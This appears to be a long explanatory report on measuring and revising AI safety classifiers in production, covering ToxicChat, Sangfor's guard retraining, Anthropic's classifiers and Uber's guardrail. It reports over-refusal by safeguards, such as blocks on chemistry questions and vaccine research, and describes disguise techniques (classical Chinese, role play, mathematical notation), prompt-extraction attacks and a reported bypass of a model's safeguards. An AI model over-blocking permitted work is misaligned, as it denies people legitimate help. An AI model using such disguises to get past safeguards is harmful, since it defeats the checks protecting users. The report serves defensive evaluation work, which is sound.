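Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) created *ToxicChat*, a public dataset that many later studies have used as a stand-in for live traffic. They took 10,166 opening messages from an online demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and labelled about 7% of them toxic. Most toxicity classifiers at the time were trained on social media posts, where people state their views instead of asking for things.

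| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6% |
| Google's Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% |

The last two rows use the same small language model, so the gap between them comes from the training data. It could reflect the style of the messages, the definition of toxicity or both.

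Perspective's very low recall is partly due to its threshold. Lin and colleagues tested it at the recommended threshold of 0.7, but they used about 0.04 when relying on it to decide which messages people needed to label. In a trial at the lower threshold, it missed only one of 48 toxic messages. It also sent 39% of all messages for review, including about a third of the permitted ones, so a company could hardly use either threshold.

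The dataset counts jailbreaks as toxic even when their wording is innocent. This explains little of OpenAI's low score, though it may be an unfair test of a filter for abusive language. Jailbreaks made up about a quarter of the toxic messages, and OpenAI's service caught 10.5% of the jailbreaks. Given its overall score, it must have caught only about 12% of the other toxic messages.

Several current models reach an F1 of about 80% on ToxicChat. Some of that is real progress, but the messages have been public since 2023, and developers now train on them. The security company Sangfor, for example, used samples from the dataset to train its guard.

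### Six threats in Sangfor's traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of a commercial guard on live traffic. Sangfor, a Chinese company, released the guard on 30 March 2026. It has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 200,000 examples in Chinese and English, most of which Sangfor's staff prepared to meet customers' requirements.

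Between April and June, Sangfor identified 15 kinds of violation that the guard needed to cover. The study follows six of them. Three disguise a familiar harm by writing it in classical Chinese, as role play or in mathematical notation. The other three are content that the guard had never learned to flag: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

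| Test | Sangfor, March | Qwen3Guard-8B | Sangfor, after six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (public) | 86.3 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| S-Eval (public) | 93.7 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 21.2 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 55.4 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 63.2 | 98.2 |
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 93.4 | 96.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 86.3 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 77.6 | 97.0 |

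Nobody could have predicted the March guard's 21.6% from its results on Aegis and S-Eval, but the territorial category is unusual. One violation is a question about whether hot pot restaurants in Chongqing have switched to Korean chilli paste, which falsely assumes that the city is a South Korean municipality. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the country where its customers operate, and few companies elsewhere would want to block this question. Both guards did badly on the category mainly because neither had learned the rule.

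The failure on safety advice is more worrying. One message tells readers to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas, and almost any company would want to catch that. But the test has only 128 violations and 56 permitted messages, so its scores are less certain than those from the other tests.

### Why one threshold can't repair both errors

The March guard scored an F1 of 84.1% on role play despite a very high false positive rate. It caught 97.4% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 66.9% of the permitted ones, such as a request to play a Roman fire chief ordering people out of a burning bathhouse. About two-thirds of the prompts in this test are violations, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 79.7%.

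On gambling, the guard made the opposite mistake. It caught only 42.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the permitted messages.

Lowering the threshold can only add flags and raising it can only remove them, so no single threshold could catch more than 42.6% of the gambling requests while blocking less than 66.9% of the permitted role play.

Separate thresholds would help only if the system could identify which messages were role play. This is hard because role play is a format that can contain any kind of harmful content. Each threshold would also need the guard to score violations higher than permitted messages, and Ming and colleagues don't publish results at other thresholds that would help show whether it does. Sangfor retrained the guard instead of setting separate thresholds.

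### From a missed message to a new version

Sangfor's security staff learn about new ways to disguise harmful content from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and online forums. New kinds of harmful content are harder to notice because their wording looks ordinary, and customers report most of them. A bank, for example, might report that requests for gambling advice are getting through.

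Software also searches for unfamiliar traffic. It uses similarity search to find the ten training examples closest in meaning to each message, then averages the distances:

novelty = (1/10) × sum over the ten examples of (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists of numbers that represent two messages point in the same direction, so a message that matched all ten examples would have a novelty of zero. The software keeps messages that are more novel than 99% of the training examples, whose novelty is measured against one another. Even if the traffic hadn't changed, about 10,000 messages in a million would pass. The software therefore groups similar messages and shows staff only groups of at least 30, so they may never see a very rare threat.

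A person then decides whether a group is a new harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise. If it is a harm, staff write a description and choose at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours. Sangfor deliberately keeps the human step, partly because it makes the training data harder for attackers to corrupt.

Language models next generate about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half permitted. When the disguise is new, they rewrite both harmful and harmless requests in that style, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat classical Chinese itself as a violation. When the content is new, the permitted examples stay close to the harmful topic. One asks how banks can use data analysis to prevent illegal money flows, which shares some vocabulary with gambling requests but has a different purpose. A model then checks every label against the boundary staff have confirmed.

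The next step rebalances the examples around the current guard's mistakes. The guard classifies each example eight times. If it gets any answer wrong, or its average confidence is 80% or less, the example counts as hard and stays in the training set. The system also adds easy examples, half as many as the hard ones for the label the guard handles better and a quarter as many for the other label.

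For gambling, rebalancing left 2,740 of the 4,000 examples and produced an F1 of 98.6%, compared with 97.3% for training on all 4,000 and 90.1% for training on the hard examples alone. On role play, the rebalanced and full sets scored almost the same. The method's main benefit is probably a smaller training set, which matters because Sangfor keeps the selected examples from every round.

Each update starts again from the original base model and trains on all the accumulated examples. Sangfor can then discard a bad update without carrying its errors forward. The new version must pass a release test:

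- If its F1 on the new threat is at least 95%, and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points, Sangfor can release it.
- If its F1 on the new threat is below 90%, the system generates new data. After a second failure, staff take over.
- In all other cases, the guard gets a round of reinforcement learning that penalises misses more heavily than false alarms, and then takes the test again.

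An update takes about 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. The system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats.

The release test uses F1, which can be high even when the false positive rate is also high. With the mix of prompts in the role-play set, a version that caught every violation but blocked a fifth of the permitted prompts would barely pass. The actual update blocked only 1.7% of permitted prompts. But the published rule includes no check on ordinary traffic, where most of a company's false alarms would occur.

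### What retraining shows about the cause

The results after each update come close to a controlled experiment. The second update added the territorial claims, the fourth added gambling and the sixth added mathematical notation. The table shows F1 scores as percentages.

| Threat | March | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
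| Gambling | 52.4 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each score changes fairly little until the guard receives examples of that threat, then jumps. The guard had 1.7 billion parameters throughout, so it was never too small for the task. Ming and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 20.3% on the territorial claims after training on the March data and 99.5% after all six updates. This is strong evidence that a lack of relevant examples caused most of the gap.

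A written policy might have worked too, but the study didn't test one. The researchers ran Qwen3Guard and the other rival guards with their official prompts, which didn't include Sangfor's rule on territory. YuFeng-XGuard can accept additional rules, but it ran without this one and scored 10.6%.

The study is much weaker evidence of how well the guard protected Sangfor's customers overall. The company chose these threats because they had gone undetected. It also built the tests partly from the guard's past errors, both missed violations and permitted messages wrongly flagged, which lowers the guard's scores. The tests can't consist only of such errors, since the March guard caught 97.4% of the harmful role play. Sangfor doesn't say how common each threat is, so the guard could have failed on most territorial claims and still caught nearly all the violations in its traffic.

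The scores of 97% to 99% are also for the narrow threats that the training examples imitated. As a separate check, Ming and colleagues tested the guard on attacks recreated or borrowed from three methods published outside the company, which use the same disguises. These tests contain only violations, so their F1 can't reflect false alarms, and recall equals F1 / (2 − F1). By that formula, recall rose from 56–70% in March to 86–94% after six updates, which means the guard still missed up to one in seven attacks.

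### How often developers' safeguards refuse

Uber has published error rates from production, but most developers publish only how often a safeguard refuses. Anthropic has published the most detailed record, which covers classifiers meant to stop people from jailbreaking Claude to get help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version refused about 1.74%, and one limited to chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to Claude's existing refusal rate. That increase amounted to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant.

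Anthropic set the thresholds for several versions using the public WildChat conversations, which allows a direct comparison with live traffic. The last three rows come from *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

| Version | Refusal rate or limit on WildChat | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons classifiers, 2025 | At most 0.5 points extra on multi-turn conversations | 0.38 points extra |
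| Separate checks on questions and answers | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |

Live traffic produced fewer refusals than WildChat in the two direct comparisons (the middle rows). For the classifier that reads questions and answers together, the refusal rate on live traffic was less than half the rate on WildChat. Claude's users may have asked fewer questions that resembled weapons research. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% was measured over a month in shadow mode, in December 2025.

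False-positive rates were much higher on tests made of difficult science questions. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, but only 1.50% of those in MMLU, a broader and easier one. A chemistry publisher might well see a rate closer to these than to Claude.ai's average.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with Claude Fable 5. At its launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model triggered in less than 5% of sessions. But the model's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 38 points, so the safeguards must have affected at least 38% of the questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed itself, 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards diverted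 to a weaker model, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that about 15% of the tasks were diverted.

The 5% rate for Fable 5 is a share of sessions, while the 0.05% rate for the earlier classifiers is a share of queries, so the two aren't directly comparable. Neither rate measures recall. Anthropic's evidence on recall comes from people it paid to attack the system, not from labelled live traffic.

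### Languages and long conversations

There is little live evidence on languages other than English. Only about 5% of the training examples for OpenAI's 2022 model were in other languages, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested it on them. Over 99% of ToxicChat is in English. Ming and colleagues cover Chinese and English but don't report separate scores for the two languages.

The only threat Sangfor's update system couldn't handle was an attack in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training. The models that generate Sangfor's training examples are weak in such languages, so the new examples were poor too. Synthetic data may therefore help least in the languages where real examples are hardest to find.

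Classical Chinese is a rare case in which a published attack was harder to catch than live traffic. Qwen3Guard-8B caught at least 88% of the violations in Sangfor's messages, based on its F1 of 93.4%, but only about 44% of the attacks that the researchers recreated from a published method. Such methods search for wording that gets past a model's defences, while many real users probably make less effort.

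The evidence on long conversations is even weaker. Lin and colleagues used only the first message of each conversation. When they also gave a classifier the chatbot's reply, its F1 rose only from 72.1% to 72.6%. Sangfor's system handles single requests or one question with its answer, because nearly all of its customers' traffic takes that form.

Anthropic's attack tests suggest that reading questions and answers together helps against people who hide a request in fragments or have the model answer in code words. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to a system that checked questions and answers separately, and two in 226,000 queries to a classifier that read both together. The lower rate is encouraging, but with only two cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

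### New harms and changes over time

Sangfor's 15 threats in about two months average one every four days. The rate gives some indication of how quickly a guard's training data can fall behind, but it also depends on how hard staff and customers were looking. It doesn't show how fast a guard's overall recall declines without updates.

Harmful content in ordinary wording can also get past systems designed to adapt automatically. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when its detector flags prompts as unusual. The detector never flagged the territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, so AdaptiveGuard did not retrain on either. Its F1 score on the territorial claims was 18.8%, lower than that of Sangfor's original guard.

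Updates can also change a safeguard's false positive rate. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A software company that had measured the refusal rate at launch would have needed to measure it again three weeks later.

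The biology safeguards blocked almost every biology question at launch, and the August update removed most of those blocks. By September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. But that rate depends on how Anthropic defines a violation. In August, the safeguards still diverted dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so they could regularly block a vaccine researcher without Anthropic counting any of those blocks as false positives.

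## Testing and revising a safeguard in production

A safeguard's error rates can shift whenever its rules, model or users change, so a company has to keep measuring those rates after launch. Uber described how it does this in an October 2026 paper on *Persona Guardrail*, a classifier that checks messages to and from its customer-facing assistants. The paper covers everything from writing the rules to withdrawing a bad update, but it omits some numbers that an outsider would need to judge the results.

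### Lists of allowed and prohibited requests

Guard models usually check for harmful content. Uber's guard model also keeps each assistant to its job, so a ride-booking assistant shouldn't give medical advice even if the advice is sound. Each assistant has a plain-language list of the kinds of request customers may make and another of the kinds it must refuse, plus a similar pair of lists for its own replies.

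A language model writes the first allowed list by reading the assistant's code, instructions and tools and working out what customers are supposed to ask for. Uber then runs the safeguard in shadow mode and adds legitimate requests that the list missed. The prohibited list covers known attacks, such as attempts to extract the assistant's hidden instructions. It can also include out-of-scope requests if the team in charge of the assistant wants them refused.

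A general language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the lists and the message and outputs a single token, allow or block. Uber also tried a fine-tuned classifier, which worked well on the assistants in its training data but less well on new ones. With written lists, one model can serve every assistant.

### What each list caught on 2,180 messages

Uber built a test called PAGE to compare ways of writing the lists. It has 2,180 labelled messages for four invented assistants, which handle office email and files, Slack, banking and travel. Of the messages, 1,004 are legitimate, 500 are attacks and 496 are out of scope. The other 180 are mixed, such as a valid booking request followed by an instruction to send data to a stranger.

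To create the hardest out-of-scope messages, Uber took 288 messages that were legitimate for one assistant and assigned them to another, so a hotel booking became a violation for the bank's assistant. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote much of the remaining text but refused to write attacks, so Uber generated most of those from templates.

The table leaves out the mixed messages.

| What the classifier received | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Legitimate messages wrongly blocked |
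|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Prohibited list | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowed list, first version | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowed list, revised | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Allowed and prohibited lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The prohibited list failed on out-of-scope messages because it consisted of attacks, and nobody can list everything a bank's assistant shouldn't discuss. Even a general description did better, since it at least included the assistant's purpose.

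Using both lists caught 27 more violations than using the revised allowed list alone, but wrongly blocked 46 more legitimate messages. Half the messages in the test were violations. If only 1% of live messages were violations, using both lists would catch about three more violations per 10,000 messages and wrongly block about 450 more legitimate messages.

Uber concludes that the allowed list is enough by itself, but its production policies still include prohibited lists, and all its assistants share a central list of common attacks. The paper mentions one advantage of the central list, that a new entry applies to every assistant at once, but doesn't explain why Uber still uses prohibited lists given the test result.

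PAGE takes its labels from the same allowed lists that the classifier uses, so it measures how well the classifier applies a list, not whether the list matches what customers need. If the travel assistant's list omitted refunds, a blocked refund request could count as a correct decision.

Uber also revised the allowed list by studying the classifier's mistakes on PAGE, which could have fitted the list too closely to that test. To check, Uber split the messages in half. The first version caught 81.5% of out-of-scope messages in one half, and the revised version caught 93.6% in the other, which wasn't used for the revision. The gain therefore seems real, although the paper doesn't say whether near-copies of a message could appear in both halves. In a three-way split, a further revision cut the share of violations allowed through from 5.1% to 2.7%. Each part had about 330 violations, so these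 rates represent roughly 17 and 9 violations, and the difference could be due to chance.

The averages hide differences between assistants. With the revised list, the classifier wrongly blocked 6.4% of legitimate messages for the banking assistant but 0.8% for the travel assistant. It also blocked 92.2% of the mixed messages. If a company's policy is to serve the legitimate part of such messages, these blocks count as false positives, and the false positive rate rises from 3.6% to 17.1%.

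### Why Uber chose a model that misses more attacks

Before choosing a model, Uber compared five candidates on messages for one of its production assistants. The legitimate messages came in three sets: the most frequent requests, a random sample and a broader collection.

| Model | Legitimate messages approved | Out-of-scope messages let through | Attacks let through | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
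| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

The chosen model let through the largest share of attacks. But if 100 in 10,000 messages were attacks, Qwen3-8B would stop only eight more of them than the chosen model, and it would block about 700 to 1,500 legitimate messages, compared with at most about 100 for the chosen model.

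Qwen3-VL-30B is a stronger alternative because it halves the number of missed attacks and wrongly blocks at most 4% of legitimate messages. Uber rejected it because it was too slow. The company wants 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds, since each customer waits for one check on the question and another on the answer. Uber also ruled out hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic because of network delays.

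Uber has since made its checks much faster. About 93% of the text the classifier reads is instructions and lists that are the same every time, so the server can reuse its work on that part. In a test on a single processor, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% finished within about 61 milliseconds, not counting network delays. Qwen3-VL-30B might now meet the limit, but Uber doesn't report how fast it would be on the new system.

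### One policy change from proposal to release

Suppose the bank used Uber's process. The bank has just added a way to dispute card payments, and the safeguard is blocking customers who ask about it because the allowed list doesn't include disputes.

Before anyone edits the list, staff collect examples and divide them into discovery examples, which show what is going wrong, and held-out examples, which are used only to test the new version. To limit leakage between the two sets, Uber keeps near-copies, related conversations and variants of the same attack together on the same side of the split. It also limits how many live examples can come from one source, so that a persistent user can't steer the policy.

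Live messages arrive without labels, so a stronger language model reads each one alongside the assistant's rules and decides whether the message is permitted, without seeing the safeguard's verdict. Independent reviewers then judge the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree, since both models can make the same mistake.

Another program groups the errors among the discovery examples and suggests changes to a copy of the list. It can't change labels, approve its own suggestions or edit the live policy. For the bank, it might suggest adding "help with disputing a card payment" to the allowed requests.

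The draft must then meet fixed limits for security, wrong blocks, reliability and speed on each of three pools of examples. A curated pool of clear cases shows whether the change has broken something that used to work. An adversarial pool contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the third pool comes from live traffic. The bank's adversarial pool should probably include a request to see another customer's payments that is presented as a dispute.

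After a person approves the draft, it runs in shadow mode on a sample of live messages. If the old and new lists produce the same verdict on 99,700 of 100,000 messages, reviewers need to read only the other 300 to compare the two lists.

| Change in verdict | Permitted messages | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked before, now allowed (270) | 250 | 20 |
| Allowed before, now blocked (30) | 20 | 10 |

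The new list makes 230 fewer wrong blocks and misses 10 more violations. If a wrong block costs £4 and a miss costs £76, as with the bank's errors on investment advice, the change would save £920 and cost £760. The bank might reasonably ask for tighter wording before making the change. The comparison doesn't reveal any error that both lists make.

Some evidence suggests that shadow mode finds problems that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to the software of embodied agents (AI systems that control a body such as a robot). In each repetition of the experiment, shadow mode revealed 25 problems that isolated tests had missed, including 17 cases where behaviour had drifted from policy. Text filters may differ, but they also receive inputs in production that nobody thought to test.

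Uber enforces the new policy on a limited scale before adopting it fully, because shadow mode can't show how customers react to a block. It uses the same frozen copy of the lists throughout, so the version that goes live is the one it tested. If something goes wrong, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous copy. This doesn't require a new software release, because the lists are separate from the software that runs the model. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a similar platform, which runs several versions of a guardrail side by side and moves customers to a new version gradually.

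Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes the company's general system for machine-learning models, which automatically restores the previous version if error rates, response times or processor use exceed set limits. Those limits are good at catching technical faults, but a safeguard could stay within all of them while blocking the wrong customers, so the bank would also need people to read a sample of the new blocks.

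Careful review slows the response to a new attack that is spreading. Sangfor retrains its guard instead of editing a list, and Ming and colleagues say that the pace of its updates now depends on how quickly new threats surface and pass release review.

### Uber's error rates in production

Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production. Both are lower than the revised allowed list's rates on PAGE, which were 3.6% and 4.7%.

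The false-block rate is believable because PAGE is deliberately difficult while most live requests are routine, and because the chosen model had already approved 99% to 100% of legitimate messages in the earlier comparison.

The false-allow rate is harder to interpret, because in that comparison the same model let through 15% of attacks and 5% of out-of-scope messages. Uber may have improved its lists since then, or real violations may be easier to spot. The rate may also have a different denominator from the one on PAGE, where it is the share of violations that the classifier allows. If the production figure is a share of all messages, a low rate is very weak evidence that the safeguard works. Where 1% of messages are violations, a safeguard that blocked nothing would have a false-allow rate of 1%.

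The paper omits the denominators, the number of messages reviewed, the period and the share of live messages that were violations. It also omits how Uber chose the messages used to calculate the two rates. Uber's reviewers concentrate on cases where two models disagree, which are more likely to be errors, so the rates would be misleading unless Uber corrected for this.

The system rejects another 2.1% of production prompts without checking them because they are too long. That is about 500 of the 23,738 prompts in the sample Uber describes. If even half of these were legitimate, they alone would push the share of legitimate prompts rejected above 1%, so the published rate probably excludes them.

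Uber also keeps its exact production prompt secret for security reasons, but it tested what would happen if attackers learned the lists. Language models acting as attackers were given the exact text of the allowed list and several attempts each. The safeguard still blocked more than 85% of attacks from the most capable model. The attacking models refused 17% to 71% of first attempts, so a determined person might do better. The tests also don't cover attacks that build up over several messages, or actions that an assistant takes before it replies.

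### Estimating how many violations get through

A company can estimate a safeguard's error rates by having people label random samples of its traffic. This is easiest for blocked messages. If a safeguard blocks 1,000 of a million messages and an audit suggests that 600 of those are violations, its estimated precision is 60%.

Recall also depends on violations among the 999,000 messages that passed. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 of these, chosen at random, and find two violations.

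missed violations ≈ 2 / 5,000 × 999,000 ≈ 400

recall ≈ 600 / (600 + 400) = 60%

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two messages. If samples of 5,000 contained 7.2 violations on average, 2.5% of them would still contain two or fewer. If the average were only 0.24, 2.5% would contain two or more. Those limits correspond to about 1,440 and 48 missed violations, so the 95% interval for recall runs from roughly 29% to 93%. The interval treats the 600 as exact, so it should be wider if reviewers checked only a sample of the blocked messages.

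*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies the same problem in searches for legal documents, where lawyers need to know how many relevant documents a search has missed. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors works badly for rare items. Here it would put the lower limit for missed violations below zero. Webber recommends a Bayesian method, which would give an interval of about 32% to 88% for the bank.

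Webber also warns that a small sample can make recall look perfect. If 400 violations got through, a random sample of 5,000 would have about a one in seven chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 1,000 would have about a two in three chance. People who audit their own system therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small.

#### When an audit finds no violations

A test can find no errors in n trials even when the true error rate, p, is above zero. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so rates up to about 3/n remain plausible. An audit that found no violations in 5,000 passed messages would be consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.06%, or about 600 missed violations in this example. Recall could then be as low as 50%.

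#### Sampling by score

Reading more messages improves the estimate, but slowly. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, aimed to estimate the rate of missed violations to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. This requires a random sample of about 96/p messages, where p is the true rate. At the bank's rate of 2 in 5,000, that is 240,000 messages, which would take 4,000 hours to read at one minute each.

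A more efficient method is to divide the passed messages into groups by score and sample each group separately. Missed violations are more common just below the threshold. The company then multiplies the violation rate in each group by the group's size to estimate how many violations were missed. Wei and colleagues stress that a poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still label every sampled message.

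Suppose the bank reviews 1,000 of the 9,000 highest-scoring passed messages and 4,000 of the other 990,000. Reviewers find 40 violations in the first group and none in the second. This gives an estimate of 40 / 1,000 × 9,000 = 360 missed violations and a recall of about 63%. With Webber's method, the interval narrows from 32–88% to about 38–67% for the same amount of reading.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. By the 3/n rule, even if a sample of 4,000 messages contains no violations, the group could still contain up to about 740. A single violation in that sample would represent about 248 messages and cut estimated recall to 50%. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a way to build image classifiers quickly, notes the problem of extremely large weights and uses unweighted samples instead. Unweighted samples are reasonable for finding difficult test cases,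 but they don't measure recall on live traffic.

In experiments, the savings in labelling depend on how well the score separates the groups. Wei and colleagues tested a keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, where sampling by score reduced labelling by up to half. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a similar result for a central bank's text classifier, which looked for paragraphs about wages in notes of interviews with companies. Sampling by score cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

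The keyword filter also shows why a company should publish recall instead of accuracy. It classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but found only a third of the toxic ones. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" and possible error rate of their automated moderation but doesn't define either term. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall.

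### When the classifier doesn't answer

A safeguard can also fail because the classifier is down or too slow. The system then either lets the message through unchecked (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed). Vendors have chosen different defaults.

| Service | If the check doesn't finish |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | The request goes ahead without filtering |
| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | The platform skips the Model Armor check and continues |
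| Cloudflare's AI Gateway | It blocks the request if any category is set to "block"; categories set to "flag" let it through |
| LiteLLM's connection to Prisma AIRS | It blocks the request by default, but the company can choose to allow it |

A message that a safeguard didn't check can look like one that passed. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, an unchecked request still returns the usual success code, and the application has to look for an error message inside the filter results. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the platform also skips the check in regions where Model Armor isn't available. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a company that makes testing software, advises companies to count skipped checks separately from clean results. Otherwise, an outage would look like a drop in violations.

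A safeguard can fail to block content even without an outage. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, if an assistant streams its reply through one of the company's interfaces, the safeguard checks the reply and logs the result but doesn't block anything. A tester who looked only at the log could conclude that the safeguard was working.

The cost rule for thresholds can also help a company choose between failing open and failing closed. Without a classifier score, the bank's best estimate of the probability that a reply is a violation is the share of all replies that are violations. Suppose one reply in 1,000 gives investment advice. At a million replies a month, a one-hour classifier outage affects about 1,400 replies. Blocking them all would cost about £5,600. Letting them through would release one or two replies with advice, at an expected cost of £106. The bank should let them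 through, log them, and check them once the classifier is back.

AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), the notes to a podcast on software testing, advises that when a safeguard check fails, the application should always stop rather than send an unchecked reply. That is right when a single miss could be catastrophic, or when the assistant can move money. It is also safer if attackers can cause the failure, for instance by sending messages so long that the check times out, because the unchecked messages would then be far more dangerous than average. The podcast also suggests deliberately causing a timeout during a test conversation to see what the application does, which is useful whether or not the application is designed to stop.

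The timeout length matters too. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* gives a default of 10 seconds, so if the question and the answer are checked separately and an outage affects both checks, a customer could wait 20 seconds.

### Appeals against a block

When the bank wrongly blocks a customer's message, the customer needs help straight away, but changing the policy requires the full release process, so it makes sense to handle the two separately. Support staff can answer the customer's question, and someone in compliance can later decide whether the block was right under the written policy. At Uber, developers or security analysts periodically review misclassified messages, but the paper doesn't describe a way for customers to appeal.

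Appeals are a good source of discovery examples but a poor measure of error rates. In the audit example, the safeguard wrongly blocked 400 messages. If one affected customer in 20 complained, the bank would receive 20 appeals and might underestimate the problem. Customers also have little reason to report violations that got through, unless the reply harmed them. Some people will appeal correct blocks, so a large number of appeals isn't by itself a reason to relax a rule.

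Companies that use a hosted filter may need to appeal to the vendor as well. In a 2026 thread on Microsoft's forum, *azure openai api content filtering problems*, a customer said the filter had blocked a harmless prompt, and blocked it again after staff removed anything that might be misread. Someone replied that an application for modified guardrails had failed. Another customer, jaehyung1.lee, noticed that the filter had begun to rate previously blocked content as less severe, and asked for a history of changes. These are anecdotes, but a company with its own stored test messages could at least show when a filter's results had changed.

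### Privacy limits on keeping messages

Audits intrude on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. To find two violations in 5,000 passed messages, the bank's reviewers have to read 4,998 innocent ones, some of which will mention debts, illnesses or divorces.

Uber's routine records include the verdict, the assistant, the policy version, the time taken and the outcome, but not the text of messages. This is enough to link a jump in blocks to a particular update. When staff need the text, Uber keeps only a sample, removes or redacts unnecessary details, restricts who can read it, and deletes it after a limited period. The paper doesn't give the length of that period.

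A hosted service may not keep the messages. Microsoft says it doesn't store prompts or replies for content filtering, or use them to improve the filter without consent. That protects customers, but the bank then has to collect its own audit sample.

Redaction can also remove the evidence that a reviewer needs. If software replaces every account number with a blank, the reviewer can't tell whether the assistant gave a customer her own number or somebody else's. Replacing each number with a consistent label, such as "account A" or "account B", would preserve that difference without revealing the number.

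Deletion also causes a problem when the model changes, because the bank needs stored messages to check its threshold. It can keep the old scores and labels, but the new model can't score deleted messages. The bank could rewrite a small set of messages with invented names and details and keep those for longer. It would still need a fresh sample of real messages from time to time, since the rewritten ones gradually stop resembling what customers send.
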